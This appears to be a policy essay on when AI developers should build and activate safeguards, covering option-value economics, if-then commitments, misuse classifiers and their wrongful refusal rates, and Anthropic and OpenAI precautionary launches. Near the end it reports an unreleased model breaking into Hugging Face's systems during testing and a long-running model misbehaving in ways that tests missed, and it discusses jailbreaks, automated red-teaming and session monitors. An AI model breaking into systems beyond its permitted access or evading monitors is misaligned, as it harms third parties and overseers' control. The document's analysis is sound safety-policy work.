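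Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck developed a similar theory for business investment, and Fisher showed that the two are formally equivalent. In one of their simple cases, a firm can build a factory now or wait a year to see whether prices rise or fall. With invented numbers, the factory costs 1,000, earns 100 this year, and then earns either 150 or 50 a year forever, with equal probability. The firm discounts the future at 10% a year. Building now has an expected profit of 100. Waiting lets the firm build only if prices rise, which increases its expected profit to 295 in today's money. An investment can therefore be profitable and still be worth postponing. Simulations in *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (1982) suggest that a firm may do best to wait until the benefits are twice the costs.

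Both building a classifier and launching without one can be irreversible. Money spent on a classifier is gone if the model proves safe, while a launch without one could allow an attack that does permanent damage. Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, explains that the sunk cost of a policy is a reason to wait, while permanent damage is a reason to act even if an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits comes out against it.

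Pindyck also uses a model of pollution to work out how long society should wait before acting. In the model, a policy has a sunk cost, and the damage from each unit of pollution changes unpredictably. Uncertainty multiplies the level of damage at which society should act by γ/(γ − 1), where γ depends on the discount rate and on how quickly the damage changes. If the discount rate is 4%, the damage varies by about 20% a year and there is no upward trend, γ is 2. Society should then wait until the damage is twice the level that would justify acting under a standard calculation.

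That doubling is hard to apply to AI safeguards. Pollution in the model builds up gradually, so waiting another year adds a year's worth of pollution, but a launch can expose the public to the whole danger in a day. The policy in the model also cuts emissions as soon as society adopts it, while a classifier takes months to develop.

Research on construction projects suggests that uncertainty is a weaker reason to wait when building takes a long time. Maoz (2008), in *Time-to-Build and the Inverse U-Shape Investment-Uncertainty Relationship*, found that uncertainty discourages investment in projects that can be built quickly, but can encourage it over some range when construction takes long enough. *Time-to-Build and Capacity Choice* shows that if construction takes longer than a certain time and the discount rate is zero, an investor should follow the same plan as if there were no uncertainty.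 A firm that waits until demand is obvious will still be building during the best years. These models concern commercial projects, but an AI developer has much the same problem if a classifier isn't ready when the danger arrives.

### What a developer can learn by waiting

Fisher points out that an option to postpone has value only if the decision maker learns something in the meantime. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, distinguish between learning that requires going ahead with a project and learning that doesn't. Biologists can study the plants in a forest without cutting it down, so the owner can wait for their results, but an oil company may have to drill before it knows whether there is any oil. If people can learn only by going ahead, the case for going ahead at least partway is stronger.

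A developer can learn a lot about a model's capabilities by testing it privately before release. Private tests are less useful for finding out which tricks attackers will use against a classifier, or how many nurses and chemistry teachers it will block. Gans (2024) argues that the case for delaying AI depends on whether harms can be discovered before people use it. If regulators discover harms mainly by watching people use AI, faster adoption reveals them sooner, and this argument is stronger if adoption is reversible. It applies well to a filter that irritates customers, but badly to a model that helps someone release a virus, because the first clear evidence might be an epidemic. A developer can still learn some of what a full release would reveal by giving the model to a few vetted users and expanding access gradually.

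Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, also conclude that adoption should be gradual when society learns about the risks over time. In their model, the best path starts slowly and speeds up. The published version adds that if the damage is large and proportional to the technology's productivity, faster productivity growth should lead to slower adoption. A more productive technology offers more, but the losses from misuse also grow, and society hasn't yet learned how likely they are. This result depends on damage growing with capability. That seems plausible for hacking, because attackers and defenders use the same skills to find flaws, but less plausible for a model that mainly gets better at translation.

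Acemoglu and Lensman also find that firms won't choose the best pace if they don't bear all the damage themselves. The same problem arises in the worked comparison if the company bears only a tenth of the harm, or 5 instead of 50. Waiting then costs the company 7.4*p* instead of 16.4*p*, so it will build now only if *p* is above about 22%, even though building now is better for everyone together when *p* is above 6%.

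Regulators usually don't know how a company learns about its own technology. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) look for a policy that works without that knowledge. They propose an adaptive speed limit, which caps how much a company can scale up a technology in a given time. In their model, this policy gives the best worst-case guarantee, whether the company learns by expanding or by waiting. A speed limit can guarantee a developer some time to build a safeguard, though it doesn't determine which safeguard to build.

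### Collingridge's dilemma and the evidence dilemma

Waiting for evidence has option value only if decision makers can still act once it arrives. David Collingridge, who wrote *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), doubted that they can. He argued that change is easy early on, when nobody can foresee the need for it, but that by the time the need is apparent, "change has become expensive, difficult and time consuming" (reprinted in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?*, 2012).

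*Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, explains that control becomes harder over time because people and institutions adjust their behaviour to a technology, and those who benefit from it resist restrictions. If a company adds a filter six months after launch, it takes away something its customers already use, and some may have built products on it. The same filter would probably cause fewer complaints on launch day. Collingridge's answer was to favour decisions that are easy to correct, which is a good argument for releasing a model through the developer's servers before publishing its weights.

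*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), to which more than 100 experts contributed, describes a similar "evidence dilemma" for governments. Capabilities improve quickly, but evidence about their risks comes slowly and is hard to assess. The report warns that acting too early can entrench ineffective measures, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed.

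The worked comparison leaves out the risk of entrenching a measure that doesn't work. A company can drop a classifier that fails, but a law requiring it may last for years, and the staff who maintain it aren't working on a better one. This makes early action riskier for a legislature than for a company. It is also a reason for early rules to require a result, such as a classifier that withstands expert attack, instead of a particular technique.

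### If-then commitments

An if-then commitment is a promise to have certain safeguards in place if a model has a certain capability, and to delay development or deployment if the safeguards aren't ready. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, explains it in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). Most frontier safety policies with capability thresholds have this form.

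His main example concerns chemical and biological weapons. He calls the capability that triggers the safeguards a tripwire. Here, it is the ability to advise someone well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon, which he suggests might mean more than 10%. He has in mind a person with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise. If a model can do this, its developer may deploy it only in a way that reliably stops determined users from getting such advice, and must store the weights where terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain them. If the developer can't do both, it shouldn't deploy the model or even keep it.

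The best argument for such commitments is that people can agree to them without agreeing on *p*. Someone who expects the capability next year will expect the safeguards then too, while someone who thinks it will never arrive will expect to pay for little more than testing. A commitment also gives a company a reason to plan ahead. Karnofsky describes a roadmap in which the company predicts when its models will reach the tripwire and hires enough people to have the safeguards ready by then.

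An if-then commitment does little good if the company waits for clear proof before acting, which is the waiting option in the worked comparison, with its 3.5-month delay. Karnofsky recommends a safety buffer and says it will probably never be possible to rule the capability out completely. With a large enough buffer, the commitment becomes a rule for early action, and the disagreement about *p* turns into a disagreement about the size of the buffer.

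If-then commitments therefore depend on the developer noticing the capability early enough and being willing to stop. Suppose the test is perfect, but the developer honours its promise only half the time and otherwise launches a dangerous model without the classifier. The expected loss from waiting is then *p* × (0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 50) = 29*p*, the same as if the test missed half of all dangerous models. Long pauses are the hardest to keep to, so preparing early, which shortens the pause, also makes the promise more believable. Karnofsky doesn't expect voluntary commitments to hold companies back from large commercial opportunities in the long run, and he wants regulation to reinforce these commitments. He also discusses escape clauses, which would let a company abandon its commitment if a less careful rival were close to overtaking it.

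*Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes that companies act as if they had committed a few years ago to pause if models met certain conditions. It lists conditions that someone might have written in 2020, such as a model that appears to deceive people or pretends to share its developers' aims. The post argues that models have now met or nearly met all of them, and that companies should therefore pause. Nobody made these commitments in 2020, and it is easy to write conditions in hindsight that existing models meet, so the post doesn't show that companies break their promises. However, a company can undermine a real commitment in a similar way by redefining a threshold as its models approach it. Publishing the threshold and the exact test in advance makes this easier to spot.

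### The case for acting early

The worked comparison supports acting early because tests miss things and some harms are much larger than the burden of a safeguard. Another reason to act early is that developers learn to make safeguards by using them. Karnofsky (2024) argues in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* that companies should develop risk management the way they develop products, by releasing an early version and improving it. A company that holds back its first classifier until a model is certainly dangerous will discover the classifier's faults when they can do the most harm.

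Fisher and Hanemann's oil well example applies here too, with the safeguard in place of the well. Suppose an early classifier imposes a burden of 2 units on legitimate users during its first release, and the company learns enough from that release to cut the burden to 1 unit for each of the next three. The early release then burdens users by 2 units now but spares them 3 later, provided the company will need the classifier on all of those models anyway. If it never needs the classifier, users will have borne the 2 units for no benefit.

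The argument also doesn't require the company to foresee a particular danger, because some safeguards are useful against many. Karnofsky's example is strong security for model weights, which could help with risks that nobody has thought of yet. Monitoring internal use probably could too. But a filter for one kind of biology question requires a more specific forecast.

Acting early depends on the company being able and willing to correct its mistakes. It has to measure how many legitimate requests the classifier blocks, and loosen or remove it if the danger doesn't appear. That may be hard, because a manager who removes a safeguard takes the blame if something goes wrong, while blocked users mostly go unnoticed. It would help to set an end date, for example by announcing that the classifier will lapse after six months unless new tests justify keeping it.

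Some past restrictions on technology were hard to justify afterwards. The US government once restricted exports of encryption software and proposed always having a way to read private messages, because it feared that encryption would help criminals. Court rulings and executive action eventually rolled these restrictions back, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. Restrictions can also discourage work that they don't forbid. Gans cites a study by Galasso and Luo, who found that patenting of medical implants fell by 35% after a possible extension of product liability.

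### The case for waiting and building resilience

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, give the most developed argument against acting on forecasts of catastrophe. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they reject calculations that multiply a harm by its probability. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car accident from millions of earlier ones, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the rules. Neither method works for an AI catastrophe, because there are no similar past events and no precise model. Estimates of its probability are personal judgements, and they often differ by orders of magnitude.

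If that is right, a threshold of 6% is of little use, since one expert may say 0.1% and another 30%. But forecasters can predict whether a model will reach a certain score on a test and later check the prediction. Although they have often been wrong, they can learn from their errors. Estimating how much harm would follow is much closer to what Narayanan and Kapoor have in mind, so their criticism applies more to the 50 than to *p*.

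A company that refuses to estimate *p* still has to choose. It might compare regrets, meaning how much worse each option could turn out than the best choice in hindsight. With a perfect test and no loss to users, the largest regret is 1 for building now, 2 for preparing and 7 for waiting. This favours building now, so doubts about probabilities don't automatically support waiting. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that the comparison leaves out what users and defenders lose when a company restricts a useful model. They say that both the direction and the size of restrictions' effects are uncertain.

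Their alternative is resilience, which means making society better able to withstand and recover from harm, whatever its source. They favour policies that help whichever view of AI is right, such as early warning systems, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and better defences against known risks. For biology, they recommend screening synthetic DNA orders and tracking access to dangerous materials, because an attacker with good instructions still needs equipment and practical skill. For computer security, they want more help for schools, hospitals and power grids.

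*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a later essay by the same authors, also published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, develops the argument. Programs that find software flaws faster than any human have been freely available for years, and defenders gained a great deal from them because they had better access to their own systems than attackers do. Models that anyone can download are only months behind the best closed ones, so restricting a closed model gives society little time to prepare. If society uses that time badly, it will be unprepared when downloadable models gain the same capability.

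Much of this argument is against governments banning or licensing models, and it is weaker against a company building a classifier for its own product. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that good testing before deployment could give defenders more time. A delay of a few months is about long enough to build the hypothetical classifier or repair a batch of serious software flaws, so whether it is worthwhile depends on how people use it.

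The case for resilience holds only if the worst harms are limited enough to recover from and somebody builds the defences. In the worked comparison, if better defences cut the harm from 50 to 5, the company could reasonably prepare and wait for its test for most values of *p* below 22%. But the company has to base its decision on the defences that exist when it launches, and it can't assume that hospitals have updated their software or that DNA suppliers screen their orders. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves think the US government is bad at the ordinary policymaking that resilience requires, and describe its record so far as underwhelming.

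## Preparing safeguards early and applying them before proof

Anthropic and OpenAI have started building safeguards before any model needed them, and have switched safeguards on without knowing whether a model had crossed a threshold. Both have published enough dates and test results for outsiders to judge how much time this gained and roughly how large the drawbacks were.

### Anthropic's dated goals

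A company that doesn't know when a danger will arrive can still set a deadline for being ready. Anthropic does this in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals introduced with the 2026 rewrite of its policy. Anthropic (2026) wants the list to act as a "forcing function", because many of the goals need several departments to work together and a public date gives them a reason to. Missing a goal would mostly just embarrass the company, and GovAI notes that Anthropic itself says falling short would "reflect poorly" on it.

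One of Anthropic's original goals, set on 19 February 2026, was to improve its red-teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses before someone else does. Anthropic pays outsiders to report jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's protections. By 1 January 2027, it aimed to have an internal method that would find jailbreaks in its chemical and biological weapons classifiers at least as well as all these outsiders together. It had only "moderate confidence" that it would succeed.

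Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) describes how staff built an automated attacker and compared it with the entries that outsiders had submitted between April and September. They finished on 6 October, 87 days early. The comparison used eight test questions and three generations of the biological weapons classifier, 24 combinations in all. The automated attacker beat the best human entry in 23 of them and matched it in the other. It took one or two days, while the human contests took weeks or months.

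Anthropic judged its own success, and the comparison covered only biological weapons, although the goal also mentioned chemical ones. The result is still useful for timing, because testing is part of a classifier's lead time. If testing by outside attackers takes six of the hypothetical classifier's seventeen weeks, an automated attacker that needs two days would cut the lead time to about eleven weeks, though engineers would still need time to fix whatever it found.

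Other goals went less smoothly. In April, Anthropic gave itself until 15 May to work out what it would take to run its main systems under extreme security. Ten days before the deadline, it moved the date to 30 September so that staff could work on more ordinary security improvements. It broadly met the new deadline but put little work into physical security. Anthropic also had an alignment goal due on 1 October, which it retired on 19 October. It had stopped a routine review of training data because the review found nothing that existing reviews had missed, and it had tested its arguments about alignment less extensively than intended.

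These changes may well have been sensible, and Anthropic keeps the old versions online for comparison. But if a company can revise its goals this easily, a date on the list is weak evidence that a safeguard will be ready by then.

The dates also have to fit the company's own forecasts. Anthropic considers it plausible that AI could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027, and it expects to have met most of its goals by then. Its broadest security goal, a general hardening against theft and tampering, isn't due until 1 July 2027, so some of that work will be months late if the early forecast is right.

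thezvi objects that the 2026 policy leaves Anthropic "almost no meaningful commitments" about decisions to release models. The Roadmap doesn't fill that gap, because its goals have dates but aren't conditions for a launch. It makes it more likely that a safeguard exists when a model needs one, and leaves open what happens if it doesn't.

### OpenAI's advance notices

On 18 June 2025, OpenAI said publicly that it expected upcoming models to reach "High" in biology, the level at which a model could meaningfully help a novice with basic training to create a biological or chemical threat. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) lists the preparations. The company was training models to answer sensitive biology questions in general terms, without the step-by-step detail a novice would need. Monitors on every product with a frontier model blocked suspicious answers and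 passed some cases to human reviewers. OpenAI also paired biologists with people skilled at breaking AI safeguards, because few experts have both skills.

OpenAI was already running early versions of these measures on o3, which it judged to be below "High". Staff used that experience to improve the software and fix problems in the human review process while mistakes were less dangerous. Karnofsky expects this benefit from releasing a safeguard early.

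On 10 December 2025, OpenAI gave a similar notice for cybersecurity. "High" here means that a model can develop working attacks that exploit unreported flaws in well-defended systems, or give meaningful help with complex, stealthy intrusions into companies or industrial sites. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) reports that scores on capture-the-flag exercises, in which a player breaks into a practice system to find hidden text, rose from 27% for GPT-5 in August to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. Some of that rise probably came from comparing a general model with one specialised in code, but it was still a good reason to start work on safeguards.

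From then on, OpenAI planned and tested as though each new model could reach "High". It trained models to refuse clear abuse while still helping defenders, and set up monitoring that could block an answer or send the request to a less capable model. It also planned a trusted access programme to give vetted security workers abilities unavailable to other users. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that OpenAI was particularly concerned about models working on their own for longer, which makes brute-force attacks more practical.

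Neither notice named a model or a date, so a hospital's security team couldn't tell whether it had a day or a year to prepare. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 the day after the cybersecurity notice but didn't treat that model as "High". The notices were probably more useful inside OpenAI, where staff knew the release schedule. They also made it harder for the company to claim later that a dangerous result had surprised it.

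### What a misuse classifier costs

Starting early is easier to justify if the safeguard takes little compute to run. Anthropic's classifiers are the best documented. Staff first list prohibited uses, clearly permitted uses, and uses that may be acceptable but are close to dangerous ones. An AI model then generates example requests and answers of each kind, and Anthropic trains the classifier on them. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), which introduced the system to customers, reported only "moderate compute overhead".

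In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found that their classifiers cut the success rate of automated jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4%, but refused an extra 0.38% of real traffic and added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model. A successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), reduced needless refusals to 0.05%. It also cut computation fortyfold compared with a simpler version of the new design, because a lightweight classifier screens every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a classifier that needs more computation.

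For a company that spends $100 million a year running its models, 23.7% is almost $24 million. The wrongful refusals look small by comparison, at about 3,800 per million conversations for the first system and about 500 for the second.

But wrongful refusals don't fall evenly, so an average over all users can greatly understate how much a classifier hinders the people it affects. If 1% of conversations concern biology and all the wrongful refusals are among them, an overall rate of 0.38% means that 38% of biology conversations are wrongly refused. At an overall rate of 0.05%, the figure is 5%. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026), which draws on interviews, found that safeguards often get in the way of beneficial biology work.

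When a danger is rare, a classifier can also block far more harmless conversations than dangerous ones. Suppose one conversation in a million is a real attempt to make a biological weapon. In ten million conversations, a classifier with a 0.05% error rate would wrongly block about 5,000 and correctly block at most ten. A company therefore can't treat one block as proof of bad intent. It needs human reviewers or further checks, which also cost money. Anthropic also exempts some organisations from certain blocks after checking who they are and how they have used its models.

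A classifier that misses 4.4% of automated attacks falls far short of what OpenAI said it wanted for biology. Futurism quotes OpenAI's Johannes Heidecke as saying that neither 99% nor "one in 100,000 performance" would be sufficient. Developers therefore supplement the classifier with account suspensions and continued attack testing.

### Ruling danger out

Precautionary activation means applying a threshold's safeguards because the developer can't rule out that a model has crossed it. A model with unclear test results therefore gets the stronger safeguards. Developers usually ask whether a model is dangerous, not whether they can rule that out, so they would release the same model with ordinary protection.

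Some of Anthropic's tests have one cut-off for ruling out a danger and another for confirming it. In one set of virology tasks, a score below 50% is evidence against the danger, and a score above 80% is evidence for it. A model that scores 65%, between the two cut-offs, would need new safeguards under a precautionary policy but not under one that requires proof of danger.

Suppose a company thinks each of ten models has a 20% chance of having crossed a danger threshold. If it waits for proof that its tests can't provide, it can expect to release about two dangerous models without safeguards. If it applies safeguards whenever it can't rule out the danger, it protects the public from those two but burdens the users of the other eight. Better tests would reduce the number of unclear cases, so a company that dislikes the burden has a reason to improve them.

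That reason may fade once the safeguards are running, because a clear finding of danger would then change very little. A precaution can therefore become permanent without anyone establishing whether it was needed. Anthropic promised to keep testing Opus 4 and said it might remove the protections if the model turned out to be below the threshold. OpenAI's safety documents have kept the cautious wording for later models, and still described the company as "treating" GPT-5.5 and its biology model GPT-Rosalind-5.5 as High.

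Ruling out danger also becomes harder as models improve. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that this required judgements "more subjective than we would like". To avoid relying on such judgements, it had already promised at the launch of Opus 4.5 to publish a report on the risk of sabotage for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable, whether or not the model had crossed the threshold.

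### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic made the first of these precautionary decisions on 22 May 2025, when it launched Claude Opus 4 with AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), its name for a set of protections against misuse and theft. The relevant threshold concerned helping people with a basic technical background with weapons.

The evidence was mixed. In a trial described in Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also had Opus 4, with its safeguards removed, scored 63%, a 2.53-fold improvement. Anthropic had decided beforehand that an improvement of up to 2.8-fold would keep the risk acceptable and that a fivefold improvement would add significant risk.

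Opus 4 was therefore below the acceptable limit, but not by enough to be reassuring. The improvement would have reached the limit of 2.8 times if the internet-only group had averaged 22.5% instead of 25%, and the margin of error on that group's score was 13 percentage points. However, every participant's plan contained at least one critical failure, and turning a written plan into a working weapon would take much more work.

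Other tests also gave conflicting results. Opus 4 scored 83% on one virology task, above the level that counts towards confirming danger, and 72% on another, in the uncertain range. Specialists from the consultancy Deloitte found that the model substantially increased the risk at certain stages of acquiring a weapon, but made errors that would have stopped many attackers. It beat human experts on 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, one fewer than its predecessor and well short of the 27 that would have caused alarm.

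Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, explained the decision in an interview quoted in Xataka On's *Claude 4 Envisions a Future Where AI Models Could Blackmail*. He said the company wasn't claiming to know that the model was risky, but it was "close enough that we can't rule it out". Anthropic could rule out the risk for the smaller Claude Sonnet 4, released the same day. Sonnet 4 improved planning scores by only 1.7 times and kept the ordinary protections.

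The safeguards for Opus 4 included the new classifiers, payments for reported jailbreaks, and monitoring of online forums where people trade jailbreaks. Anthropic also used more than 100 security controls to protect the weights, including a limit on how fast data can leave the systems that store them. Because the weights are a very large file, a thief would need a long time to copy them out under this limit, and staff would have a better chance of noticing.

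Anthropic had its ASL-3 safeguards ready for Opus 4 because it started long before testing the model. In October 2024, it published plans for the safeguards and said it was already building them. After releasing Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, it decided to protect its next most advanced model whether or not tests showed a need. Opus 4 came out 87 days after 3.7 Sonnet. If Anthropic had waited for 3.7 Sonnet's results before starting a classifier that takes four months, the classifier would have been finished about five weeks after Opus 4's release.

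### The change to the security standard

On 14 May 2025, eight days before the launch, Anthropic narrowed the range of thieves that ASL-3 security had to stop. The standard had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working under state control. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised insiders.

Ryan Greenblatt argued that Anthropic had lowered the requirement at the last minute in order to meet it. The new wording appeared to count any employee with access to systems that process the weights as a sophisticated insider, which he thought might include a large share of the technical staff. He also doubted that a company could be well protected against criminal gangs but not against such employees, since hackers often get in by taking over an employee's account.

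Anthropic listed the change publicly and called it "a minor revision". In its account of the launch, the company says ASL-3 is meant for sophisticated non-state attackers, and lists defences against more sophisticated insiders as something to improve. It also required two people to approve access to the weights, which makes theft by a single employee harder. These details don't explain why Anthropic had to change the standard that week.

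The timing makes Greenblatt's suspicion reasonable. Anthropic's October 2024 plans included an insider-threat programme and simulated insider attacks, so the company had known about the problem for at least seven months. It may have found while doing this work that the original standard was unrealistic, which would be a good reason to change it. But a company that revises a standard just before it has to meet it should explain what it could not achieve, because otherwise outsiders can't tell whether it was correcting the standard or avoiding a missed deadline.

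*Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* makes a different complaint about the same launch. In 2023, Anthropic had promised to define the next level, ASL-4, by the time it reached ASL-3, but the May 2025 policy contained no public definition. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. In both disputes, Anthropic applied its safeguards early but had also changed the rules defining readiness.

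### ChatGPT agent and GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI first activated safeguards as a precaution for ChatGPT agent, a system that browses the web, runs code and carries out tasks for a user. OpenAI treated the system as "High" in biology and chemistry at its release on 17 July 2025. In the system card, OpenAI stated that it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

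The safeguards were mostly those in the June notice, including refusals of dangerous requests, constant monitoring and action against users who broke the rules. OpenAI could be ready just 29 days after that notice because its deep research system had come close to the threshold in February and early versions of the safeguards were running on o3 by June.

GPT-5.3-Codex, a model specialised in programming, followed on 5 February 2026. It was the first model OpenAI treated as "High" in cybersecurity, and the reasoning in its system card was almost the same. OpenAI lacked definitive proof that the model had reached the threshold but could not rule it out. It opened the trusted access programme it had promised in December and sent some suspicious requests to a less capable model.

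Rerouting is less disruptive to users than refusal because someone with an innocent question still gets an answer, though perhaps a worse one. But it also makes false alarms harder to notice. A programmer who gets a poor answer may blame the model and not realize that a safety system intervened, so OpenAI would receive fewer complaints than if it had blocked the request.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI faced the same uncertainty at a higher level with GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August 2026, it announced that it "cannot rule out" that the unreleased model had reached "Critical" in cybersecurity. That level covers models that can find and exploit new flaws, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack, with little or no human help.

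A "Critical" model needs safeguards during development, so they were in effect already due. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter controls. Maundrill (2026) reports in *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* that the work was still on hold on 18 August while OpenAI moved it to more secure systems. The company had also expanded its monitoring of what models do. Classifiers pick out suspicious activity, and automated investigators then examine the model's reasoning and tool use. OpenAI designed the system to raise an alert within 30 minutes.

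On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached the threshold. Amelia Glaese, an OpenAI vice president, said that with suitable tools Astra could discover new flaws and turn them into working attacks on many well-defended targets without step-by-step human direction (Reuters, in Claims Journal, *OpenAI Says Upcoming Model Is So Capable It Requires Stronger Guardrails*, 2026). OpenAI had made Astra less willing to carry out harmful requests and would watch for signs that it had got past its safeguards. A limited rollout began on 3 September.

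Astra is the only one of the four models whose developer soon confirmed the suspicion, 25 days after announcing it. Anthropic could switch on protections it had already built for Opus 4, but OpenAI had to stop some of its work on Astra while it prepared them. A company that can't rule out a risk can always pause, but pausing delays work that could continue if the safeguard were ready.

The table compares the dates of the four decisions. The public warning for Opus 4 came at the launch of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, when Anthropic acknowledged that its next models might need stronger protection.

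| Model | Safeguard level | Public warning | Release | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | ASL-3, mainly for biology | 24 February 2025 | 22 May 2025 | 87 |
| ChatGPT agent | High, biology and chemistry | 18 June 2025 | 17 July 2025 | 29 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | High, cybersecurity | 10 December 2025 | 5 February 2026 | 57 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Critical, cybersecurity | 7 August 2026 | 3 September 2026 (limited) | 27 |

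None of these intervals is long enough to prepare a classifier that takes four months. The companies knew more than they published, so they probably had more warning than these intervals suggest. Still, where preparation is well documented, it began well before the public warning. A competitor or hospital that waited for the announcement to start preparing would have been too late in every case.

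### Did precaution come too soon?

The best evidence that it did comes from a laboratory trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Shen Zhou Hong et al., 2026). The trial randomly assigned 153 novices to work with AI models or with only the internet. From June to August 2025, they attempted laboratory tasks that together represent the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet-only group.

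These percentages correspond to four people out of 77 and five out of 76, so most people in both groups failed. AI made no detectable difference to the main result. This is strong evidence that a chatbot of that period could not reliably enable a beginner to make a virus. It also suggests that written tests exaggerate the danger, since Opus 4 more than doubled people's planning scores.

However, the trial had so few successes that it could easily have missed a real effect. A rough 95% range for the difference runs from about nine percentage points worse with AI to six points better, so AI could have nearly doubled the success rate. The researchers would have needed about 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling.

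The trial also showed signs of a smaller benefit. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. In cell culture (keeping living cells growing in a dish), 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without. When the researchers pooled the results, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes no benefit, so the estimate is more a reason to run a larger trial than a finding in itself.

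The trial doesn't show what a trained biologist, or a group that kept trying for a year, could do with AI. It also gives no direct evidence about the models of 2026. By February 2026, Anthropic was describing its most powerful models as able to give significant help to people with basic technical backgrounds. If that description is right, the protections on Opus 4 were at most nine months early.

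The trial also couldn't have informed the decision in May 2025, because it hadn't started when Opus 4 came out. The results appeared nine months later, after Anthropic had released several better models. A company that insisted on this kind of evidence would have launched all of these models with ordinary protection.

In biology, Anthropic probably applied safeguards before its models became dangerous. This was a modest burden for most users and a larger one for biologists. By September 2026, the company had three generations of classifiers to test, and the published rate of needless refusals had fallen by almost 90%. Much of that work would have been wasted if its models had remained harmless, but starting early left the company better prepared for harmful ones.

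In cybersecurity, by contrast, the precaution came late, if anything. OpenAI went from treating a model as "High" to being unable to rule out "Critical" in six months, and the stricter safeguards weren't ready for internal work when it needed them. But starting sooner would also have had greater drawbacks, because restrictions on cybersecurity requests hold up defenders too. Glaese warned that Astra's safeguards may "sometimes slow, pause, or stop legitimate work".

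## Safety conditions before training and internal use

OpenAI stopped some of its work on Astra in August 2026, almost four weeks before the first customers got access to the model. A safety check at release would have come too late, because a model can cause harm or be stolen while the developer is still training and testing it.

During reinforcement learning, developers often give a model tools, such as the ability to run programs, and let it work through many tasks with little supervision. In July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face's systems during testing, as Constantin reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026).

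Internal deployment gives a model access to more systems. OpenAI's staff can connect a model to the wider internet, Slack, the company's code and its internal systems, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

Some failures also appear only once people start using a model. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for very long periods. When a limited group of staff used the model, it behaved in unwanted ways that the company's existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, improved the model's alignment and added a monitor that follows a whole session instead of judging each action separately. It then restored limited access.

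OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour than before, and OpenAI judged what they missed to be low-severity. The test was rough because a model doesn't always repeat what it did the first time.

Some failures may appear only when a model is in use, so earlier tests cannot rule them out. Before deploying a model internally, a developer therefore needs evidence that it would notice a failure and could stop the model in time, as well as evidence that the model usually behaves well.

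### OpenAI's August pauses

Immediately after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters if they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more restricted way to run code, and staff then reviewed projects one by one to decide which could resume.

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). During the pause, staff strengthened the research systems, attacked them to find weaknesses and extended monitoring. The largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 18 August because OpenAI wanted more evidence of alignment from smaller runs before starting it.

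Developers can reasonably look for that evidence in smaller runs, but these can miss problems that appear only in more capable models, just as they can when used to forecast capabilities. A model may start to misbehave only when it is capable enough to benefit from misbehaving. Alignment can also get worse between closely related versions, as OpenAI found with GPT-6.1 Astra, which it later withheld.

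OpenAI paused work that didn't meet its new security requirements and set no end date for the pause. Glaese told reporters that researchers could not proceed until their runs met the requirements, however long that took, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. OpenAI moved safety and alignment projects to the more secure systems first, which kept the pause from delaying some of the research needed to end it.

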